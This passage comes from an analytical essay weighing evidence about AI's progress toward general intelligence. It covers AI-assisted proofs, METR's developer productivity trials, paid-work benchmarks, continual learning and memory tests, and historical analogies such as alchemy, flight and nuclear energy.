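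So an expert chose the direction, and Claude contributed some of the main ideas and most of the technical work. It is hard to say how much of the success depended on Alpöge, but an earlier attempt offers a rough comparison. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed, but it improved a bound on the fraction of zeros that obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that, even on a very optimistic view, there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself.

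Maynard may have been right about those approaches, since the November proof apparently took a different route. But several things changed between August and November. Alpöge guided the work, the version of Claude may have been different, and Alpöge's published timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Measuring how much each of these mattered would require a controlled comparison, such as giving the same version of Claude the same problem without Alpöge's guidance.

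Other results involved much less human help. In October OpenAI released hundreds of proofs at once, and Torres cites a *Quanta* report that most of them came from a single prompt. None of the problems is as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, but the proofs are strong evidence that AI can sometimes do new mathematics without an expert's help.

It also matters which system produced a result, as the AGI Society noted about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, but these results don't show that either model can do both.

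That makes results from public models especially useful, because other people can try the same model on other problems. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Anthropic had released the model to the public only a few weeks earlier, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The conjecture was that any function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind if it meets a certain simple condition. Alpöge and Claude found a function that meets the condition but has no such inverse. A counterexample is much easier to check than a long proof, and Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that mathematicians had verified this one by the next morning.

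### Whether the problems were selected

Mathematics has thousands of open problems. If an AI attempts them all and its developer announces the ones it solves, the list will look impressive even if those problems happened to suit AI and had received little attention from people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, thinks the Riemann hypothesis answers this objection. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called it "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign". Nobody can say that Anthropic found an obscure problem Claude could solve and only then declared it important. This is a good reply for this proof, but it doesn't show how often AI fails at problems of similar difficulty. Measuring that would require a list of all the attempts, including the failures.

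The proof also came much earlier than people expected. Just before the announcement, the prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was still around 2035. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of successful forecasters had given a 10% chance that, by the end of the year, anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

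These forecasts show that people underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence of broad ability, because hardly anyone expected a narrow system to produce the proof this year either. Williams thinks the skill involved may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even Yudkowsky limited his conclusion to "anything you can definitely test". He expects the methods to make AI very good at such tasks, and he worries that they include making better AI.

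The evidence from the other sciences is less clear. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that AI systems can now do so much of a research project that the scientist may only have to set the goal, write the prompt and supervise. The paper also lists false statements, opaque reasoning and the need for human oversight as continuing problems. In most sciences, no program can check a result in a day as Lean can, so it takes longer to find out whether an AI's discovery is real.

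### Trials of developer productivity

A randomised trial avoids many of the problems with individual success stories. Researchers randomly decide when people may use AI, so any consistent difference in results should come from the AI.

The best-known trial of this kind is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and two colleagues at METR. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

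| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** |

The programmers were slower with AI but still believed it had made them faster. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore poor evidence, including when a company reports that its staff feel more productive.

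The trial shows less about what AI could do. The participants were experts working on large projects they knew very well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for changes. They had much less to gain from an assistant than newcomers would. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They also warned that their results didn't apply to other settings or to future models. By November 2026 the best models could do far longer tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

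METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows a speedup.

However, METR considers these numbers unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

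In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI, AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 60% on the other 40, for an average saving of 27%. If programmers keep half of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 19%, and if they keep out all 40, it falls to 5%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore concludes that recent models do speed programmers up, by more than the raw data suggest, but it doesn't say by how much. It was also difficult to tell how long any one task in the trial took, because some programmers now run several AI agents at once and work on something else while they wait. This problem will get worse as AI improves.

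### Measuring output instead

Counts of what people produce are easier to collect than trial results but harder to interpret. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. If the extra bugs and reviews use up the time that AI saves, the developers' employers gain little.

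Anthropic reported that, in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job and people tend to write more code for each result when code is easier to produce. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried several economic models that allow for this, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. But he assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, and Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can make code longer without making it do more. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

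METR later examined Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

If this is right, it is some of the most important evidence about AI from outside the tests, because it concerns a whole research programme rather than a single task. But outsiders can't check much of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling also shows up on the Epoch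 Capabilities Index, so this evidence isn't entirely independent of benchmarks.

### Benchmarks of paid work

Some benchmarks fall between an ordinary test and real employment. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each requires a finished piece of work, such as a report. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other professionals compared AI output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the tasks, roughly triple the rate of the previous year's models.

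Margondai and colleagues trust the trend more than the level, partly because the graders often disagreed with one another and OpenAI was testing its own models. They also object to the popular claim that AI does these tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply, because that figure leaves out the time and money spent explaining the task, checking the output and fitting it into the rest of the work.

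A comparison with an expert can also hide how bad the worst work is. If an AI's reports are slightly better than a consultant's 55% of the time but contain a disastrous mistake 5% of the time, the AI will win most of the comparisons, but a client may still prefer the consultant.

AI did worse when the work was longer or less self-contained. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with 175 tasks and simulated colleagues, the best agents that Margondai and colleagues cite finished about 30% of the tasks on their own. In Vending-Bench, a simulated small business, every model had some runs that went irrecoverably wrong. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts with two hours each, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours each.

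Those results come from models of 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of what AI can't do now. But Epoch AI tried the best models on its own staff's work and found that the gap had not closed by late 2026.

### Whether AI improves only where answers can be checked

AI's best results are in fields where a computer can check the answer. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning depends on scoring many attempts. A computer can check thousands of proofs or programs, but it may take a year to find out whether a business strategy or a new research direction was any good.

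In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But if they are right about the gap, progress in mathematics is weak evidence of when AI will match people at work that needs judgement.

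METR's November tests are some of the best evidence on this. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation, but did much less well on tasks that required judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. This contradicts the claim that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer, though the gap between the two kinds of task could still be growing.

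In fact, the gap can grow even if AI improves equally fast at both kinds of work. The figures below are invented. They assume that the length of task AI can do doubles every year for both kinds of work, with open-ended work always two years behind:

| | Checkable work | Open-ended work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Second year | 8 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
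| Third year | 16 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |

The gap in hours between AI's checkable and open-ended work quadruples from the first year to the third, but open-ended work is still following the same path as checkable work, two years behind.

Benjamin Todd argues for roughly this second view in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026). He says that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. One of his examples is LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He also argues that tasks differ only in how quickly and accurately someone can check them, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but take longer. Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks also helps with the rest.

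Todd is probably right that AI is improving at many tasks that people call uncheckable. But someone has to score the results to show improvement, so the examples come from tasks that people can at least partly check. Progress might be slower on tasks that nobody knows how to score. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The most useful evidence would be the delay, measured on the same open-ended tasks over several years. If it grew from two years to four, that would support Kapoor and his co-authors' position over Todd's.

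### Patel and Erdil

On 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

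The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. Automating all work is harder than matching experts, since it may also require robots, and Erdil gives a substantial 20% chance to even faster progress than Patel expects. But Erdil and Patel still draw conclusions from the same record that differ by years.

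Mathematics supports the first part of Patel's forecast better than the second. Like mathematics, much AI research has checkable results, such as whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation used to improve AI models. Matching the best experts in *every* field, including those who negotiate treaties or run hospitals, is a much bigger step. AI researchers, human or artificial, might get there by finding a method of learning that needs far fewer attempts. Todd thinks that finding one is probably a checkable task too, and could take as little as a year. If he is wrong, AI could transform mathematics and software and still take until 2040 or later to do everything else.

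METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which supports Patel's view. But it also found that AI designed no useful evaluations, which supports Erdil's. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question. A better test would be whether AI can choose productive research directions without an expert such as Alpöge.

### Slow economic effects

Sceptics can also point to the labour market, where one might expect to see a larger effect if AI can really do so much. Margondai and colleagues report that people's work shifts in experiments from producing things toward checking and directing AI, but that this shift is barely visible in labour-market data.

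This is weak evidence against capability, because there would be a delay even if AI were very capable. In early December, Astra had been out for only three months, and few companies reorganise that quickly. In late 2025, only 21% of American workers said that AI did at least some of their work. Where people do use AI, the parts of the job it doesn't speed up limit the time saved. If AI makes 30% of a job ten times faster, the whole job takes 27% less time. If only a fifth of workers use it that way, the average saving across all workers is about 5%, and extra time spent reviewing work and fixing bugs could reduce it further.

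Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think that human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI's effects appear. People who accept rapid progress in AI can therefore also predict a slow economic response, so a slow response is weak evidence about which view of AI's abilities is right.

Slow effects would become stronger evidence with time, especially for work that customers can buy online and that no law reserves for people. If AI could do the whole of such a job at a tenth of the cost, new companies could undercut existing ones without waiting for them to reorganise. If customers were still paying people full price after several years, the most likely explanation would be that AI couldn't do the whole job.

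## Whether partial progress adds up

An AI that can do nine tenths of a job may be close to doing all of it, or the last tenth may require something that getting better at the rest will never provide. So two people who agree that an AI's abilities extend to new tasks can still disagree about whether AGI is any closer, because they have different views of how abilities combine.

### The average and the weakest part

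In an additive model, such as the ten-domain AGI score, a gain in any ability brings the goal closer, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In a bottleneck model, the weakest necessary ability limits the whole system.

Suppose an AI scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its mean score is 81 and its minimum is 0. Improving the tenth ability to 80 raises the mean to 89 and the minimum to 80. Improving the other nine to 100 instead raises the mean to 90 but leaves the minimum at 0. The two improvements look about equally good under the additive model, which uses the mean, but only the first counts as progress under the bottleneck model, which uses the minimum.

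Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores from their ten domains but accept much of the bottleneck view. They compare a mind to an engine whose worst part limits its power, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* treats the two models as ends of a single family. For scores *s*₁ to *s*_n, it calculates:

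M_p = ((*s*₁^p + … + *s*_n^p) / *n*)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. At *p* = 0 the formula doesn't work, so the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores) takes its place. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1, 16% at *p* = 0 and 0% at *p* = −1.

The 16% is fragile because it depends on how the measure handles a zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so the measure replaces that score with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the result. But the measure still shows how much can depend on one weakness. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30, its ordinary mean would rise by three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to above 50%.

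A strict bottleneck model has an obvious problem, which is that it gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score of zero, although GPT-5 can do far more. I think the right model depends on how many abilities a task needs at once. Suppose there are ten abilities, a system either has each one fully or lacks it, and tasks need random combinations of them. The system can then do this share of the tasks:

| Abilities the system has | Tasks that need one ability | Tasks that need five | Tasks that need all ten |
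|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 22% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The additive model is right for tasks that need one ability, and the bottleneck model is right for tasks that need all ten. Most work probably needs some number in between. A test that measures abilities separately will make progress look steadier than it would to an employer whose work needs several of them together.

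### Goertzel's argument

In a related argument, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore suggested in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011) that human-level intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", meaning that its components are useful mainly in combination. In their simplified example, a system with all ten components matches a person, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.

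They then added a stronger assumption, that for any given task somebody can build a simple specialised program that does better than an unfinished AGI. They thought this plausible because a component that has to work with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. If both assumptions are right, specialised programs will do better than the AGI on every test until it is nearly complete. In that case, developers shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive results along the way, since "2/3 of an AGI system may not be much use".

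The argument is hard to refute because a nearly finished project and a hopeless one would both do badly on tests. Poor results would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they wouldn't help us distinguish the two. We also can't count the components already in place, because nobody has an agreed list of them. Goertzel was also building his own AGI system, OpenCog, so the argument was convenient for him. He and Wigmore acknowledged that they hadn't proved anything and wrote that they would celebrate if someone found a good measure of partial progress.

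If the argument is right, specialised programs should beat general ones on intermediate tests. We can check this prediction, and it now looks doubtful. One of the tests Goertzel and Wigmore listed was learning to play an arbitrary video game from experience. Astra, a general-purpose model, did very well at this in ARC-AGI-3, and it can also write software and check proofs.

Goertzel could reply that Astra is only a very large collection of narrow skills, not an unfinished AGI. That would save the argument, but he would then need a way to recognise an unfinished AGI other than by what it can do. He could, for example, name the missing components in advance and predict which combination of them will suddenly make a system much more capable.

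### The first-step fallacy

Goertzel and Wigmore assumed that someone could eventually build all the parts. A more pessimistic possibility is that current methods can't produce one of them at all. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to a man "hypnotized by the moon" and inching up the last branches of a tree. Every branch brings him slightly closer to the moon, but climbing will never get him there. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

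The argument has two premises:

1. Success on easy problems is good evidence that a method will solve the hard ones only if the hard ones differ in degree, not in kind.
2. The hard problems of intelligence differ in kind from the ones AI has solved.

If both premises are true, AI's early successes are not good evidence that its methods will reach human-level intelligence. The first premise seems roughly right, so most of the disagreement is about the second.

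Dreyfus defended the second premise by sorting intelligent activities into four areas. He thought digital computers could handle simple associations, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses. In his view, they could make only a little progress on complex formal problems such as chess, and none on informal activities such as using ordinary language. He argued that people manage these partly because they can tolerate ambiguity, which a machine working in discrete, unambiguous steps cannot do. He also pointed to a pattern of early success followed by stagnation. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and Bar-Hillel had concluded that researchers had solved only the simplest problems.

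The best evidence that a method has a limit is an explanation of why it must have one. We know that no tree reaches the moon because we know how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is. The equivalent in computing would be a proof that a certain kind of program cannot solve a certain problem, however much computing power it has.

Shrinking gains are weaker evidence, because the pattern may not continue. If successive doublings of effort raise a score by 8 points, then 4, then 2, and the pattern does continue, the total gain will never exceed 16 points. A weakness that stays the same while the abilities around it improve is also suggestive, as happened with memory storage between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Without any such evidence, failure so far shows very little.

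The best reply to Dreyfus is that some methods have kept improving past the limits predicted for them. In 1965 he argued that a chess program would either define ideas such as "danger" crudely and play badly, or get stuck in a loop working out every consequence. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching far more positions than earlier programs could. Dreyfus also thought that a machine able to use ordinary language couldn't be a digital computer. In 2025 GPT-4.5, which runs on digital computers, usually passed for human in a Turing test.

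Chess is a clearer example than language of partial progress adding up, because search remained the core of the method and much of the improvement came from faster machines. In language, researchers largely replaced hand-written rules with networks that learn from huge amounts of text. Dreyfus had recommended trying a different approach, and he may well have been right that hand-written rules could only go so far, even though he was wrong about digital computers.

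These cases show that a predicted ceiling deserves little confidence without a good explanation of what causes it, and that a ceiling on one method isn't necessarily a ceiling on AI. They don't show that today's methods have no ceiling, since anyone can pick two successes in hindsight.

### Continual learning

Critics often say that AI still lacks continual learning, long-term memory, data efficiency and reliability. If any of these is a bottleneck, progress elsewhere may matter much less than it seems.

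Continual learning means getting better at a kind of work by doing it. Developers usually leave a model's parameters fixed while people use it, so an agent can learn only from what its harness keeps, such as notes, files and the record of earlier attempts.

Some of the best evidence comes from Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, even though they could take notes. They completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who completed 20 of 21. A strategy guide from an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

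To isolate learning, Epoch AI compared the same models with ten playthroughs and with only two. In July, the extra practice made no clear difference or lowered scores. By October, it raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by five objectives in one setting, and other leading models' scores by two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. An outside audit found that the note-taking arrangements held the models back, so they may be able to learn more than these scores reflect.

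Other tests show a more limited benefit. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the same agent a series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One copy kept its files and history, and the other started afresh every time. Across five agents, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. By then, only two of the five were still ahead. Experience helped agents find good solutions sooner, but it didn't consistently lead to better ones. Most of these comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the small final difference could easily be chance.

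Continual learning therefore seems to be improving. All these gains came from saved notes and history, so a harness can partly substitute for changing the model.

### Long-term memory

An agent needs memory to learn from experience, but it can remember a great deal without learning much. Developers currently make up for models' poor long-term memory by giving them very long inputs or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs are expensive and won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

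Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much various kinds of memory help. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The highest gain was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, the simplest arrangement tested. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the same arrangement, but only 8.6% with ACE, a memory system that keeps a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. Storage was only part of the difficulty, because agents also kept outdated beliefs, for example after someone had reorganised a database they were using.

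Those results are from June and don't include Astra or Opus 5.5. Epoch AI has since found that more capable models take better notes. A harness can clearly substitute for memory over short periods, as it did for Astra in ARC-AGI-3, but it is less clear that this would work over the months a person spends learning a job. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, about a working week.

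### Data efficiency

Leading models can now learn some new tasks from very little experience. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to complete unfamiliar games. Epoch AI gave people and models the same number of practice playthroughs and reports average model scores above the human median since Astra's release.

Neither comparison counts what the models learned in training, which includes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In Chollet's terms, the comparisons show that a model with enormous priors can get by with little new experience. A harness can reduce the experience a model needs on a new task, for instance by giving it a procedure for testing its theories, but can't reduce the amount of data that went into training.

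A developer can train a model once and run millions of copies, so wasteful training may be acceptable for skills with plentiful data, such as programming. It is a much bigger problem when a model must learn about a rare disease or a company's unwritten habits, because the data may not exist.

### Reliability

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. One task is to review, repair and document the design of a computer chip. To pass a level and reach the next, an agent must meet all of about 27 criteria. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of all levels but finished only 23.3% of the tasks.

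Low error rates can produce results like these. If a system had a 99% chance of meeting each criterion, and its errors were independent, it would pass a level with 27 criteria about 76% of the time (0.99^27) and all five levels only 26% of the time.

When systems could see roughly what had gone wrong and resubmit once, the share of levels they passed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The gain would be much larger if failures were independent. A system that passed 60% of the levels it reached would then clear 28% of all levels with one attempt at each, and 61% with two. The errors were therefore probably not independent, and systems often failed the same level twice. Simply letting a model retry is a poor substitute for reliability, though a harness that can identify the exact error, as Lean does with a proof, may be a good one.

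*Continual Learning Exam* gives results from only one point in time, but reliability has improved quickly on at least one other task. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen report that leading models could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire a few months earlier. The models now win more than 90% of games on the easiest setting, but still no more than 20% on the hardest.

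## What historical analogies can show

Nobody can rerun the history of AI to see how often it leads to AGI, so people often use the history of other technologies to predict whether AI's remaining weaknesses will be overcome. Sceptics have compared AI with alchemy, and they also point to failed promises in AI's own past. People who think AGI could arrive soon compare it with powered flight and nuclear energy.

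### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and infers a further one. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two-column tables, with one column for each thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) does this for an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785. Like Earth, the other planets orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Earth supports life, so Reid thought the others might too.

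To assess an argument like this, it helps to make three lists:

- **Known similarities**, such as orbiting the Sun.
- **Known differences**, such as distance from the Sun.
- **Features nobody has compared yet.** The one that the argument infers, here life, is always on this list.

A long list of similarities doesn't make an analogy strong. Our Moon also turns on an axis and travels around the Sun with Earth, but nothing lives there, so those similarities hardly support Reid's conclusion that other planets may be inhabited. Hesse required that the known similarities be causally connected to the inferred feature, and that the two things not differ in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once learned a lot by treating heat as a fluid, but on Hesse's account they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved.

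The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers both requirements a little too strict, partly because a strong correlation can support an analogy even when nobody knows the cause. But the requirements suggest a good test for analogies about AI, which is whether the similarity is relevant to the feature someone wants to infer.

### Alchemy

Dreyfus ended his 1965 paper by comparing AI researchers to alchemists. His argument looks like this in Hesse's form:

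| | Alchemy | AI in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Early success | Alchemists distilled mercury from what looked like dirt | Programs played draughts well and proved theorems in logic |
| Later difficulty | Centuries of work turned no lead into gold | Chess and translation programs stopped improving |
| Underlying limit | Chemical methods can't turn one element into another | *Inferred:* digital computers can't match human intelligence |

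The first two rows don't establish the third. Alchemists failed because chemical reactions don't change an atom's nucleus, which determines whether the atom is lead or gold. Many projects start well, get stuck and then succeed, as computer chess did. To show that AI had a limit like alchemy's, Dreyfus needed a separate argument about what digital computers can't do. He had one, about ambiguity, but the comparison with alchemy didn't strengthen it. The AI researcher Seymour Papert attacked that argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing Dreyfus of treating a failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists.

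The analogy with alchemy works much better as a rebuttal. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote that nobody had offered any evidence, argument or proof of an insurmountable obstacle to human-level intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written it about the philosopher's stone. The alchemist would have been right that nobody had proved the task impossible, but still on the wrong track. This one case shows that an obstacle can exist even when nobody knows of one.

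Dreyfus also acknowledged that people eventually made gold from lead, by altering the atomic nucleus. An optimist can therefore use the same history to argue that the goal was achievable and only the method was wrong.

### Powered flight

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this story in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that a technology can seem decades away even to the people who are about to build it. The remark comes from Wilbur's recollection in a 1908 speech, so he may not have remembered it exactly.

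AI researchers have also said that AGI must be far off because they don't know how to build it. Someone who can't see how to solve a problem is in much the same position whether the solution is two years away or fifty. If experts are about equally likely to be pessimistic in both cases, their pessimism has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of a long wait.

It isn't evidence of a short wait either. As Yudkowsky points out, people also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

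In 1901 the pessimist was one of the leading builders, whereas in 2026 the president of OpenAI says that AGI is here and many of the doubters work elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that the timing of an invention depends on the people who know most, so outsiders with average knowledge will be the last to see it coming. That could explain the current doubts, but outsiders would also be right to doubt a company that exaggerated its progress, and the Wright brothers' story doesn't help distinguish these situations.

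### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. He later said he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom and releases more neutrons, which break up more atoms. Enrico Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

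Yudkowsky describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until late 1938. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, which was a hopeless way to generate power. He was right about the existing method but wrong to dismiss the goal. An optimist who compares AI to alchemy would say Dreyfus made much the same mistake.

Yudkowsky also cites Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. This is a weaker example of expert error than it seems, because if a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen.

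The nuclear analogy shows that one new idea can overturn an accurate assessment of current methods. But physicists soon knew that a self-sustaining chain reaction depended on how many further fissions each fission caused on average. At 0.99 the reaction dies out, while at 1.01 it grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand generations. AI researchers have no agreed number of this kind, so they can't measure whether they already have all the ideas they need.

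### AI's own disappointments

In 1957 Herbert Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", a claim much like the one Huang made 69 years later. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus reports that in October 1960 the chess program Simon had developed with Newell and Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice. Also in 1960, Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program for proving geometry theorems, wrote that hardly any expert doubted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

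Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", as Scientific American recalls. *Life* magazine, which published the forecast, also quoted him as expecting human-level intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said it had misquoted him.

Funders lost patience with AI several times, in periods now called "AI winters". American agencies cut their support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and the British government did the same to much of its AI research after a report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, when expert systems, which relied on hand-written rules, disappointed the companies that had bought them.

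The main similarity between past and present promises about AI is that both include confident forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome. This is a good reason to distrust the forecasters' dates, but much weaker evidence about the technology. The early programs failed largely because they relied on hand-written rules and slow computers, and today's models don't. Sceptics infer that today's promises will fail too, but for the analogy to cover the technology, the old and new systems would have to share whatever caused the failures. One possible shared cause is that both did best on well-defined problems, which led people to expect too much on other problems.

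Simon's forecasts were also wrong mainly about timing. A computer beat the world chess champion 30 years after his deadline, and AI has since proved important theorems.

### The reference class problem

Someone who estimates a probability from history has to decide which past cases count as similar. Those cases are called a reference class. Almost anything belongs to many reference classes, and they can give very different probabilities. For example, a healthy 40-year-old about to climb K2 belongs to the class of healthy 40-year-olds and the class of people who attempt K2, and the second has a much higher death rate.

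In his essay, Yudkowsky put AGI in the same class as flight and nuclear energy, which arrived sooner than experts expected. Drawing on equally real history, a reader in MetaFilter's discussion of the essay (2017) objected that AI had the opposite problem, since it had supposedly been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

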